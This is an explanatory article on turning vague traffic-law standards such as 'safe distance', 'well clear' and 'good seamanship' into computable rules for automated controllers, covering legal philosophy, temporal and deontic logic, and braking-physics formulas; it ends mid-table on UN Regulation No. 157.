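# Turning "safe distance", "reasonable speed" and "good seamanship" into rules an automated controller can follow

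## What open-textured rules are and what a controller needs instead

Traffic law on the road, at sea and in the air leaves operators to judge what many of their central duties require. Drivers must keep a safe distance, pilots must stay well clear and ships' officers must act with good seamanship, but the law often gives no figures for these duties. Lawyers and philosophers call such wording "open-textured". A trained person can apply it using judgement. An automated controller is a program that reads sensors and sets the steering, brakes, throttle or rudder many times a second, and it can apply only rules that somebody has already turned into arithmetic. Engineers call the work of replacing open-textured wording with computable rules "formalisation".

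### Four rules without numbers

Section 4(1) of Germany's road code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), requires drivers "in der Regel" (as a rule) to leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The Texas Transportation Code's *Maximum Speed Requirement* (2023) similarly prohibits driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the circumstances then existing".

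The COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, bind all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate. The UN's shipping agency, the IMO, reports in *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)* that states adopted them on 20 October 1972 to replace the 1960 rules, and that they came into force on 15 July 1977. Rule 8, as printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires that action to avoid a collision "result in passing at a safe distance". Where circumstances allow, the action must also be taken "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship".

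Under section 91.113 of the US federal aviation regulations, the eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, a pilot who has to give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". The section does not define "well clear".

Each of these rules is a standard, meaning that it relies on a judgement ("safe", "reasonable") instead of a measurable quantity. Some are more specific than others. The German distance rule contains a test, whether the driver could stop, which physics can partly answer, while "well clear" has no such test. Rule 6 of the COLREGs, on safe speed, is between the two. It lists six factors for every vessel, including visibility, traffic density, stopping distance and turning ability, and six more for vessels with working radar. But the list is open, since the rule introduces the factors as "among those taken into account", and it assigns them no weights.

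Legislators write standards when the right conduct depends on more circumstances than they could list in advance and they trust operators to see those circumstances for themselves. The Texas Department of Transportation, for example, says the state's speed law rests on the belief that most motorists will adjust their driving properly if they know the conditions around them.

That trust can fail even with human drivers. Montana had a speed rule much like the Texan one. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) required drivers to consider traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead. In December 1998 the Montana Supreme Court (1998) held that the offence of driving faster than was "reasonable and proper" was void for vagueness, and that a court could not convict a driver under it on speed alone. Montana then adopted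 a numerical limit of 75 miles per hour on its interstate highways, day and night, as the Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a term as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither past use of the term, nor any attempt to stipulate its meaning, nor any fact about the object settles whether the term applies.

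Waismann's first example was a cat. Somebody looks into the next room, sees a cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or revives after death. The speaker has overlooked no evidence but still cannot say whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because the word "cat" came into use among people who never had to decide such a case. His second example was gold, which seems much less open to such doubt because chemists could define it by its spectrum. Waismann asked what they would say of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also emitted a new kind of radiation. He granted that such things do not happen, but said that they might, and that the definition would then need repair.

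Shapiro and Roberts add a diagnosis that is useful for machines. In some of these examples, using the word presupposes something about the normal case (cats stay cat-sized), and the open texture becomes apparent when that presupposition fails.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a similar idea to law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. In the passage reproduced in Harvard University's *legal theory* notes, Hart concluded that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" and will also have "a penumbra of debatable cases". According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), Hart's 1961 work brought Waismann's idea into legal philosophy, although Waismann had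 mostly had empirical concepts in mind. The idea became a little broader in law, where lawyers now tend to call a term open-textured whenever it has a penumbra, even if the debatable cases are as foreseeable as a bicycle in a park.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, challenged Hart's account of the core. He imagined a group of patriots who wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008) presents the truck as a counterexample to the view Fuller took Hart to hold, that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule. The same problem arises with following distance. A car on a tow rope travels a few metres behind the vehicle in front, closer than any sensible minimum. Nobody would fine its driver for tailgating, but a program that only compared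 the gap with a number would report every tow as a violation.

### Vagueness, generality and ambiguity

"Safe distance" is also vague, which is a different problem. A vague term has borderline cases, with no sharp line between what it covers and what it doesn't. The standard example is the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. The same argument applies to the gap between cars on a motorway. At 100 km/h in dry weather, a gap of 200 metres is safe. If a gap is safe, then a gap one centimetre shorter is safe too, because no driver could tell them apart. Repeating this step 20,000 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a gap of zero is safe, yet it is hard to say at which centimetre the reasoning went wrong.

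Waismann distinguished vagueness from open texture by saying that more accurate rules remove only vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of "tall". If speakers agree to call a man tall when he measures at least 1.835 metres, there are no borderline cases left. Someone could likewise set the safe gap at 100 km/h to 60 metres, but that figure is meant for drivers who watch brake lights. If two lorries share a radio link, so that the second brakes on the same signal as the first, a gap of 15 metres may be safe only while the link holds. Making the 60-metre figure more exact would not settle whether 15 metres then counts as a "safe distance".

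Philosophers have not settled how open texture relates to vagueness. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for treating open texture as the mere possibility of vagueness, and for seeming to assume that people draw boundaries only by definition. Shapiro and Roberts decline to say whether open texture is a kind of vagueness or the reverse. The difference matters in practice to someone building a controller, whichever view is right. A designer can quickly remove vagueness by picking a number, but open texture stays in the rule and shows up later, in a situation the number was never meant for.

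Generality is easy to confuse with these properties. A general term covers many different things, but it can still be clear what those things are. "Vessel" in the COLREGs covers every kind of watercraft, including seaplanes, and this breadth causes a programmer little difficulty. "Safe distance" is general because the same phrase applies to tankers and dinghies, in fog and in sunshine. A controller can handle that by making the required distance depend on the ship and the weather, once somebody has decided how.

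An ambiguous term has two or more separate meanings, as "bank" does. "Distance" is slightly ambiguous at sea because it can mean the gap between two hulls or the range between two radar antennas. For ships 300 metres long, these can differ considerably. Ambiguity is the mildest of these problems because choosing one meaning and writing it down fixes it.

### States, predicates and thresholds

Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that replacing "driver" or "pilot" with "autonomous system" in an existing rulebook would leave it exactly as imprecise as before. For human drivers, the examiner at the driving test supplies the missing precision by interpreting the rules and watching for breaches of that interpretation. A controller needs the interpretation beforehand, in a form it can evaluate.

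A controller works with a state, which is a list of quantities measured or estimated at one moment. For a car following another, the state might consist of the gap in metres, the two speeds and an estimate of the road's grip. No sensor measures whether the gap is "safe", so somebody has to define the word in terms of the quantities in the state.

The usual device is a predicate, a function of the measured situation that returns true or false. A simple one for following distance is

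gap ≥ d_min

where d_min is the threshold, the number at which the answer switches from "complied with" to "violated". The threshold can itself be a formula. If d_min in metres is three tenths of the speed in km/h, a car at 80 km/h needs 24 metres; a gap of 30 metres returns true and a gap of 20 returns false. The heap paradox has no grip on such a predicate, because there is now exactly one place where a centimetre makes the difference. That place is the designer's choice, however, and drivers would not recognise any change in safety there.

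### Rules that hold over time

A predicate judges a single instant, while traffic rules govern conduct over a whole journey. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a stated time, supplies the missing part. Sogokon and colleagues write the duty to keep a minimum distance like this:

□[0,∞) dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min

The formula means "at all times in the future, the distance between the vehicle and the obstacle is at least d_min." The box means "always", and the brackets give the period, which here starts now and has no end. A diamond in place of the box would mean "at some time in the period", which suits a duty such as reaching a destination within ten minutes.

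Some temporal logics can calculate a trajectory's robustness, which is how far it satisfies or violates a formula, as well as whether it satisfies it. If d_min is 24 metres, a drive whose smallest gap is 30 metres has a robustness of plus 6 metres, and one whose smallest gap is 20 metres has a robustness of minus 4 metres. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) recommends this measure for nuanced duties like keeping a "sufficient" distance. Robustness distinguishes a near miss from a gross violation, but calculating it still requires a value for d_min.

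The box, which means "always", is also stricter than the law it translates. German law requires drivers to leave stopping room "as a rule", and Rule 2 of the COLREGs allows departures from the rules to avoid immediate danger. "Always" allows no exceptions, so a designer who wants them must write each one as a further formula. Partly for this reason, people formalise traffic law in small pieces. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project on unmanned aircraft that translated three short passages from some 15,000 words of Rules of the Air, one of them the duty of aircraft meeting head-on to turn right.

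### Controllers that learn

Engineers can program a controller by hand or train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Training adjusts the policy, a function that takes the current state and returns an action, such as "brake gently" or "turn ten degrees to starboard". After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward, which might be positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision. The aim is to increase the policy's total reward over time. Designers can also impose a constraint, a limit that the policy must respect even when breaking it would earn more reward. They can encode a legal duty as a penalty in the reward or as a constraint. Both options require the predicate, because training may pass through millions of states, too many for a person to judge whether the distance was safe in each one.

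### Many readings, one program

Philosophers call each admissible way of making a vague term exact a precisification. An admissible way respects the clear cases, so a rule that allowed a gap of half a metre at motorway speed would not be a precisification of "safe distance". Many precisifications remain, and legislators sometimes choose one themselves. The German code requires drivers who overtake to leave a "sufficient" gap to the side, and for cars passing pedestrians, cyclists or e-scooter riders it sets that gap at no less than 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres outside them.

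European authorities give quite different figures for following distance. The LVwG (2021), an Austrian regional administrative court, restated the settled case law that drivers must in any event keep about the distance they cover while reacting, which it put, in metres, at three tenths of the speed in km/h. CEDR, the association of European road directors, reports that an EU directive on road tunnels sets two seconds of travel for cars in normal conditions and four for heavy goods vehicles. *Safe distance*, from the Finnish road safety organisation Liikenneturva, advises as many metres as the speedometer shows in km/h on roads outside towns in good conditions, and half as many in urban areas. At 80 km/h, the rules give the following distances.

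| Rule | Vehicle | Gap at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian case law (LVwG) | any motor vehicle | 24 m |
| EU tunnel directive (CEDR) | car | 44 m |
| Finnish advice outside towns (Liikenneturva) | any | 80 m |
| German motorway rule, above 50 km/h (Bundesministerium der Justiz) | lorry over 3.5 t, or bus | 50 m |
| EU tunnel directive (CEDR) | heavy goods vehicle | 89 m |

The figures differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Austrian figure is a legal minimum, and a driver who goes below it commits an offence, while the Finnish figure is advice on driving well. So whoever picks a figure for a controller also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether it should meet the legal minimum or a standard of good driving.

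A figure does not settle the question permanently either. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1967), held that the reaction distance is usually sufficient unless circumstances call for more, so the number still depends on an open-textured standard. It also assumes a reaction time of about one second, roughly what Liikenneturva says a driver needs to react and start braking. A controller that brakes after a tenth of a second would have a reaction distance of just over 2 metres at 80 km/h. The judges were thinking of human drivers, and their formula does not settle whether that distance would be legally sufficient.

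A court can leave the exact meaning of "safe distance" open until a case arrives, but a controller has to compare the measured gap with a specific minimum distance, d_min, on every cycle. It therefore needs exactly one of the many precise interpretations that the law's wording allows.

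## Sorting the terms in a rule before choosing any number

Before choosing a number for "safe distance", a designer has to read the whole rule, mark every term that calls for judgement, and ask what kind of fact could settle each one. Only some of these terms will suit a number, and a court or road authority may already have supplied one for some of them.

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this marking with a carmaker and a law firm, for the parts of the German road code that matter on motorways. Their paper appears in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. They marked six terms in the one sentence on following distance: "distance", "preceding", "vehicle", "generally", "large enough" and "stopping behind". Even "vehicle" needed care, because the car may drive too close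 to rail vehicles if the engineers who train its cameras have a narrower idea of a vehicle than the lawyers do.

The group needed more than 600 terms. It assumed that sensors could recognise about half of them and wrote definitions for the rest. Fewer than 60 terms could not be fully defined, about half of them because the legal concept itself was vague. But 38% of the 111 rules that the group formalised depended on at least one of those terms.

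### Four classes of open term

Some open terms stand for a physical quantity. "Safe distance" can be expressed in metres, and measurements of braking or turning help determine it. Other terms concern what somebody else can perceive. A ship's turn is "readily apparent" only if a person on another ship would notice it, so the evidence has to come from observers and their instruments. Timing terms, such as "in ample time", compare the time left before a collision with the time needed to prevent it. "Good seamanship" and "due regard" refer to a practice or require an evaluation. The evidence for these is what competent people do and what courts have said about it, since no instrument measures them.

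A designer can work out what to measure from a term's class, but not how much is enough. "Safe distance", for example, is a quantity, but somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

Choosing how to express each term is a separate decision. A number suits a term when something definite changes at a certain point, such as whether a car can still stop. A degree between 0 and 1 suits a term that applies more or less strongly, with no clear cutoff. Where neither fits, a designer can still write down specific duties the term is known to include and leave the rest to a person.

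### Rule 8 of the COLREGs, clause by clause

Rule 8, on action to avoid collision, has terms from all four classes. *Rule 8* on the reference site IALA COLREG reproduces the official wording of the rule's opening paragraphs, and *Rule 8* from the sailing school Nautical Know How has paragraphs (c) and (d). The table sorts the main terms.

| Paragraph | Term | Class | Evidence that bears on it | Suitable form |
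|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "positive" | perception | whether other officers recognise a deliberate action | degree |
| (a) | "in ample time" | timing | time to closest approach, time the ship needs to turn or stop | number, varying with the ship |
| (a) | "good seamanship" | practice | court judgments, expert witnesses, training | neither |
| (b) | "readily apparent" | perception | trials with officers watching by eye and by radar | degree |
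| (b) | "small alterations" | perception | the same trials | degree |
| (c) | "sufficient sea-room" | quantity | charts, nearby traffic, the ship's turning circle | number |
| (c) | "close-quarters situation" | quantity | room that both ships still have to manoeuvre | degree |
| (c) | "in good time" | timing | time left before a close-quarters situation | number, varying with the ship |
| (c) | "substantial" | perception | size of the turn as others see it | degree |
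| (d) | "safe distance" | quantity | ship size, speed, visibility, errors in position | number, varying with the situation |
| (d) | "carefully checked" | practice | how competent officers monitor a passing ship | neither |
| (d) | "finally past and clear" | timing | whether the ships are moving apart | true or false |

The timing terms need a threshold in minutes, because the same distance can leave very different amounts of time. Two ships that meet head-on at 15 knots each will cover the two nautical miles between them in four minutes. If one ship is overtaking the other and is three knots faster, closing the same two miles takes 40 minutes.

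"Ample time" and "good time" may also be two different thresholds. According to *COLREG Rule No 08*, from the seafarers' training site Knowledge of Sea, "ample time" means enough to avoid a collision and "good time" means enough to avoid a close-quarters situation, which requires acting much earlier. This reading is unofficial, but a designer who uses one value for both terms should know that they are rejecting it.

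"Readily apparent" means apparent to an observer on another ship, "observing visually or by radar". The controller usually cannot tell which method the other officer is using, so the cautious reading is that the turn must be noticeable both ways. IALA COLREG gives a turn of 40 degrees to starboard as an example of a large, readily apparent change. Because this is a clear case rather than a minimum, it gives little guidance on a turn of 20 degrees. A graded scale of how apparent a turn is can express this better than a cutoff.

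"Good seamanship" covers more than any list of examples. One part of it, which Knowledge of Sea mentions, is to avoid making the situation worse for nearby ships. A programmer could check for this by simulating what each of those ships would have to do next, but a controller that passed the check could still fall short of good seamanship in other ways.

Small words also affect what the rule requires. Paragraphs (a) and (b) apply "if the circumstances of the case admit", but they don't list the exceptions. In paragraph (b), ships "shall" make large alterations but "should" avoid a succession of small ones. Paragraph (c) only advises that a change of course alone "may be" the most effective action. A program that required the ship to change course and never its speed would turn this advice into a duty. It would also conflict with paragraph (e), which requires a ship to slow, stop or reverse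 if necessary.

### Where an answer may already exist

A number in a statute has the most authority, but only for the cases the statute names. For example, Germany's 50-metre gap for lorries on motorways doesn't apply to cars.

Court decisions come next. German law permits overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle ahead. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) report in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that courts have set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. The three researchers found no other figure, so they used it for cars too. That is a sensible stopgap, but the judgments apply only to lorries. Courts also settle what a term covers. Earlier researchers had defined overtaking as changing lane, passing and moving back, but German courts require only passing, so a car that stays in the left lane afterwards has still overtaken.

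Official guides often give figures where the law has none. According to the insurer Allianz's *Overtaking rules in Australia*, no law specifies how close to a crest or curve overtaking becomes dangerous, but the road rules handbook of the Australian Capital Territory advises against it for drivers who cannot see clearly for at least 150 metres. Such a guide is good evidence of what an authority considers careful, but it is simplified for human readers. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 100 km/h, cover 150 metres between them in 2.7 seconds, far less time than most overtaking takes. A controller that treated 150 metres of clear view as sufficient would be misapplying the handbook's advice, which only warns against overtaking with less.

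Schedules of fines are weaker evidence. Germany's schedule raises the penalty for tailgating each time the gap shrinks by another tenth of half the speedometer reading. These steps show how seriously the authorities regard a short gap, but not which gap is long enough. Enforcement tolerance, the excess that police ignore in practice, deserves the least weight because it partly allows for measurement errors, police can change it without notice, and a driver who stays within it is still breaking the law.

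### Consulting lawyers on German motorway rules

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, combines several of these sources: the German road code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national codes), court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers.

They first extracted the rules from the legal sources, then rewrote each one in more concrete ordinary language, picked out the predicates they needed from that version, and combined these into a formula of temporal logic. The second step involves lawyers most, because a lawyer who cannot read temporal logic can still check a plain sentence. This step also separates duties that the statute combines. Section 4(1) of the German code covers both the gap to the vehicle ahead and braking without good reason, and the group split it into two rules.

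Their plain version of the distance duty also covers cut-ins. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the automated car has a set time to restore it. In simplified form, the formula is

G (same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ no cut-in during the last 3 s ⇒ safe distance kept)

where G means "always", like the box in other notations, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies".

Maierhofer and colleagues cite the statute or commentary beside each rule but give no references for the numbers, which they list as "user-defined parameters". These include the three seconds, the 20 km/h below which a speed is only "slightly higher", and the definition of congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane moving at 10 km/h or less. The list does not show whether a court, a commentator or a programmer chose each value. Anyone who later has to defend the controller's behaviour will need to know, so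 it is worth recording the source of every number when it is entered.

The group also argues that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, and that automated vehicles remove this reason by recording everything around them. This is only partly convincing, because a recording can prove that the gap was 18 metres, but whether 18 metres was enough is still a question of law.

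### Exceptions and vague terms in Queensland

Rule 140 of Queensland's road rules forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of any approaching traffic and can overtake safely. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, encoded it in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic has symbols for obligation, prohibition [F] and permission [P]. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion holds only until a stronger rule defeats it. The encoding has three lines:

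r140: ⇒ [F] overtake

r140exc: clear view ∧ can safely overtake ⇒ [P] overtake

r140exc ≫ r140

The first line has no condition, so the prohibition holds by default. The second gives permission when both conditions are true, and the third gives that permission priority over the prohibition. In ordinary logic, the first two lines would contradict each other whenever the road was clear. If information is missing, for example because the car cannot establish that it has a clear view, the exception does not apply and the prohibition stands.

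This handles the exception well but does not make the vague terms more precise. The logic still treats "clear view" and "can safely overtake" as atoms, which are statements that are true or false and are not broken down further. Their values come from 694 hand-written queries to a database, which a driving simulator updated with new measurements every 0.05 seconds.

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues later sorted the atoms by hand in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (2023). Some atoms, such as whether the driver is on a multi-lane road, were "black & white", and one query could settle each. Others required calculation. To decide whether a car could safely overtake in a marked lane, the program used methods from traffic research to check for a safe distance and a safe lane change. The thresholds therefore came from engineers,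 although the group acknowledges in its paper for Borges and colleagues that only the courts can interpret the rules with authority in Australia.

The group then asked 32 licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors, to judge 40 simulated manoeuvres, some clear cases and some borderline. If the program had calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, a gap of 1 or 20 metres was a clear case and a gap of 9 or 11 metres was borderline. The drivers agreed with the program about 85% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline ones. The researchers take the 59% as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. A threshold that was a metre or two out could have produced a similar figure, so the result supports the sorting of cases more than the exact thresholds.

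### Errors at this stage

The simplest error is to drop a term. German law requires drivers who overtake to keep a "sufficient lateral distance" and to move back to the right "as soon as possible". Esterle and colleagues left out the lateral distance because they expected the car's motion planner to keep it anyway. They relaxed the duty to move back into a ban on doing so before there is a safe distance. A car that never moved back would satisfy that formula and could be faulted only under the separate duty to keep right. Esterle and colleagues state both changes, so readers can check and object to them, which they would not know to do if a designer dropped a term silently.

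Another error is to treat a list of factors as a formula. Rule 6 of the COLREGs lists factors to consider in setting a safe speed, but it gives them no weights and allows for others. A programmer who simply adds up the listed factors has to invent the weights and leaves out anything not on the list. Some other lists can be treated as formulas. Under Rule 8(c), a change of course must be made in good time, be substantial and not lead to another close-quarters situation, so a programmer can join these three conditions with "and".

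Exceptions are also easy to lose. Queensland's rule 141 allows drivers to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if they can do so safely. In the encoding that Bhuiyan's group published in the workshop proceedings, this exception reuses an atom from another exception, which covers overtaking safely "in a marked lane". On a road without marked lanes, the program would therefore forbid a pass that the rule allows, unless another exception applied.

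The formula of Maierhofer and colleagues makes an exception for cut-ins but otherwise leaves out the "as a rule" in the German text. When they applied it to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, only 63% kept the safe distance. It is impossible to tell from that figure how many of the other drivers broke the law and how many "as a rule" would have excused.

Westhofen and colleagues kept the phrase as an atom called "generally" and wrote two versions of the distance rule. The first detects when a car has definitely complied, so it requires a sufficient gap wherever the duty might apply, which is everywhere except in a convoy. The second detects when a car has definitely broken the rule, so it reports a short gap only where the duty clearly applies, which is outside convoys and above 36 km/h. If a car pulls away from a queue at 20 km/h, close behind the next one, neither version settles the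 case, so a person has to judge it. A controller can aim to satisfy the first version, while an inspector reviewing its journeys can limit accusations to violations the second detects.

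## Deriving a safe distance from braking physics

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues point out in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that the distance needed to meet the German duty to be able to stop depends on the road surface and the speeds of both cars. School-level mechanics can turn that duty into a formula, but most of the disagreement about what is "safe" then becomes disagreement about which numbers to put into it.

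### From two stopping distances to one gap

A car that brakes at a constant rate a, in m/s², takes v/a seconds to stop from speed v. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers

v/2 × v/a = v²/(2·a)

At 130 km/h, which is 36.1 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 4.5 seconds and 81.5 metres.

Suppose now that one car follows another and the lead car brakes as hard as it can. It comes to rest v_lead²/(2·a_lead) further along the road. The follower reacts after t_react seconds, during which it holds its speed and covers v·t_react. It then brakes at a_ego ("ego" is the engineers' name for the vehicle they control) and covers another v²/(2·a_ego). The cars end up apart if the original gap plus the lead car's stopping distance is longer than everything the follower covers. Rearranging gives

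required gap = v²/(2·a_ego) − v_lead²/(2·a_lead) + v·t_react

This line rests on several assumptions. The lead car may brake fully at any moment, but it never slows faster than its brakes allow. If it hit a stationary lorry and stopped dead, the middle term would disappear, and a follower that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² would need 92 metres at 130 km/h. Each car brakes at a constant rate, although real brakes take a moment to build up pressure. The follower doesn't accelerate while it is reacting, and it knows both speeds exactly. A controller that drives exactly at the computed gap has no margin if any of these assumptions is wrong.

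The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety framework combines a safe-distance formula of this kind with a proof that vehicles will not collide if they all follow the framework's rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the framework to junctions.

### When comparing stopping points is not enough

The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the follower has the better brakes, the formula can fail to detect a collision that happens before they stop.

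Suppose the two cars are again travelling at 130 km/h, but the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of one second. The formula requires a gap of only 8.9 metres, because the follower's stronger braking makes up for most of its late start. But during that first second the lead car slows by 6 m/s and the gap shrinks by 3 metres. Once the follower starts to brake, the speed difference falls by only 2 m/s each second, so the cars take three more seconds to reach the same speed. The gap shrinks by another 9 metres in that time, so the cars need a gap of 12 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, they would pass the stopping-point test but collide about 2.6 seconds after the lead car began to brake.

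This happens only when the follower brakes harder than the lead car, is still faster when it starts braking, and would come to rest sooner. In that case the required gap is

(v − v_lead*)²/(2·(a_ego − a_lead)) + the distance lost during the reaction time

where v_lead* is the lead car's speed at the moment the follower starts to brake.

Such a case is easy to overlook, which is one reason to have a computer check the reasoning. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff did this in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), using Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that their checker accepts a gap exactly when two cars that obey the braking model cannot collide. Their first version assumed that an automated car reacts instantly. The later work with Keinholz added a reaction time, which raised the number of cases, divided by where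 the follower would stop, from three to five. While writing the proof, the group found that it also had to compare the reaction time with the time the lead car takes to stop.

The proof covers the mathematics but not the choice of inputs. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff ran the first checker on 45 minutes of traffic on US Highway 101 in California, about 3.9 million data points, and it accepted the gap in 99.74% of them. However, the checker assumed a reaction time of zero, although the drivers were human, so it would let two cars with the same speed and the same brakes drive bumper to bumper. A second version, which allowed for an error of 0.125 around the measured values, could confirm only 90.92% of the gaps as safe. The rest were not necessarily dangerous, since this version rejects any gap that it cannot prove safe for every value within the margin.

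### One speed, many safe distances

Drivers learn simpler rules. Under Germany's half-speedometer rule, the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Germany also uses this rule as the yardstick for tailgating fines. Under a two-second rule, drivers should pass a fixed point at least two seconds after the vehicle ahead. The half-speedometer rule also sets a fixed time gap, which is 1.8 seconds at any speed.

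The table compares these rules with the formula for two cars both travelling at 130 km/h. In every row that uses the formula, the lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

| Basis | Follower's braking | Reaction time | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 10.8 m |
| Formula | 8 m/s² | 1.0 s | 36.1 m |
| Formula | 6 m/s² | 0.3 s | 38.0 m |
| Formula | 6 m/s² | 1.0 s | 63.3 m |
| Half-speedometer rule | – | – | 65.0 m |
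| Two-second rule | – | – | 72.2 m |

In the first row, the braking distances cancel out, so the gap is just the 10.8 metres that the follower covers in 0.3 seconds. In the fourth, the follower needs 108.7 metres to brake and the lead car needs 81.5. Adding the 27.2-metre difference to the 36.1 metres that the follower covers during its reaction time gives a gap of 63.3 metres. Both gaps follow correctly from the same formula, though the larger is almost six times the smaller.

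The cautious values give a distance within two metres of the half-speedometer rule, but only around this speed. The rule's distance grows in proportion to speed, while the difference between two braking distances grows with the square of speed. With braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, the formula gives about 18 metres at 50 km/h, compared with 25 under the rule. Above about 138 km/h, the formula gives a longer distance than the rule.

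So two engineers can agree on the formula and still disagree about what is safe. One might argue that an automated car with good brakes should be allowed to follow at 11 metres, and the other that it should keep 63, because they assume different values for a_ego, a_lead and t_react.

### Which parameters can be measured

A controller's reaction time is the easiest parameter to measure, because engineers can record the delay between the lead car starting to slow and their own car's brakes taking hold. Even so, published values vary, including across three papers co-written by Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich. The first Rizaldi paper sets the reaction time to zero, and the second uses one second in its worked example. The third paper, *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), uses 0.4 seconds when it applies the formula to check driving decisions proposed by a large language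 model. For two cars with equal brakes at 130 km/h, the gaps would be 0, 36 and 14 metres respectively. In the second paper, the group wanted its checker to cover human drivers too, and noted that they clearly do not react instantly.

A test track can also show how hard a car brakes, but only for the tyres, load and road surface of that day. Esterle and colleagues note that the maximum deceleration is not clearly defined and may change with the road surface. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had no braking data for the vehicles on Highway 101, so they took dry-road friction values from crash reconstruction and multiplied them by gravity. This gave 7.84 m/s² for cars, 7.35 for motorcycles and 6.86 for lorries and buses. These are reasonable averages for a court reconstructing one crash, but a designer has to decide whether to rely on the braking a car usually achieves or the braking it achieves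 on nearly every road it will meet.

If the designer assumes that both cars brake equally hard, the road surface drops out of the formula, which then gives the same 10.8 metres on ice as on dry asphalt. The controller therefore ignores wet or icy roads, even if nobody intended it to. If the follower instead brakes at three quarters of the lead car's rate, as in the cautious example, halving the grip for both cars doubles the difference between their braking distances and raises the required gap from 63 to 90 metres.

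The follower's sensors cannot measure how hard the lead car could brake, so the designer has to assume a value. A sports car on good tyres can brake at 10 m/s² or more. A follower that brakes at 6 m/s² after a one-second response time needs a gap of about 80 metres behind such a car at 130 km/h, which is more than the two-second rule provides. Assuming 8 m/s² for the lead car instead means accepting that a few cars could stop too quickly for the follower. Traffic surveys could estimate how many such cars there are, but how many are acceptable is a question of policy. Whether to assume that the lead car will not stop dead is also a question of policy.

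Lin and colleagues always assume that the lead car can brake harder than their own. This cautious assumption rules out the case in which comparing stopping points fails, but it has a drawback in traffic. In one of their simulations, a car approached traffic lights at 7.7 m/s behind another vehicle, and the language model GPT-4o proposed three manoeuvres. The checker rejected the first two because they led to collisions. The third, slowing down in the same lane, avoided a collision, but the car could not restore the safe distance without breaking another German rule, the ban on braking abruptly for no good reason. The program switched to an emergency plan and stopped the car.

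### The distances in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators have fixed some of these numbers for one type of automated driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving vehicles with an automated lane keeping system. Once the driver switches it on, such a system steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane for long periods without further input. It may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 permits up to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place.

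For speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets the minimum distance as the vehicle's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap, which rises with speed. For cars and light vans, the gap is 1.2 seconds at 20 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Buses and heavier lorries need 1.6 and 2.4 seconds at those speeds. The table compares the resulting distances with those from the formula, using the same two sets of values as before and a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s².

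| Speed | Formula, 8 m/s² and 0.3 s | Formula, 6 m/s² and 1.0 s | Regulation, cars and light vans | Regulation, buses and heavier lorries |
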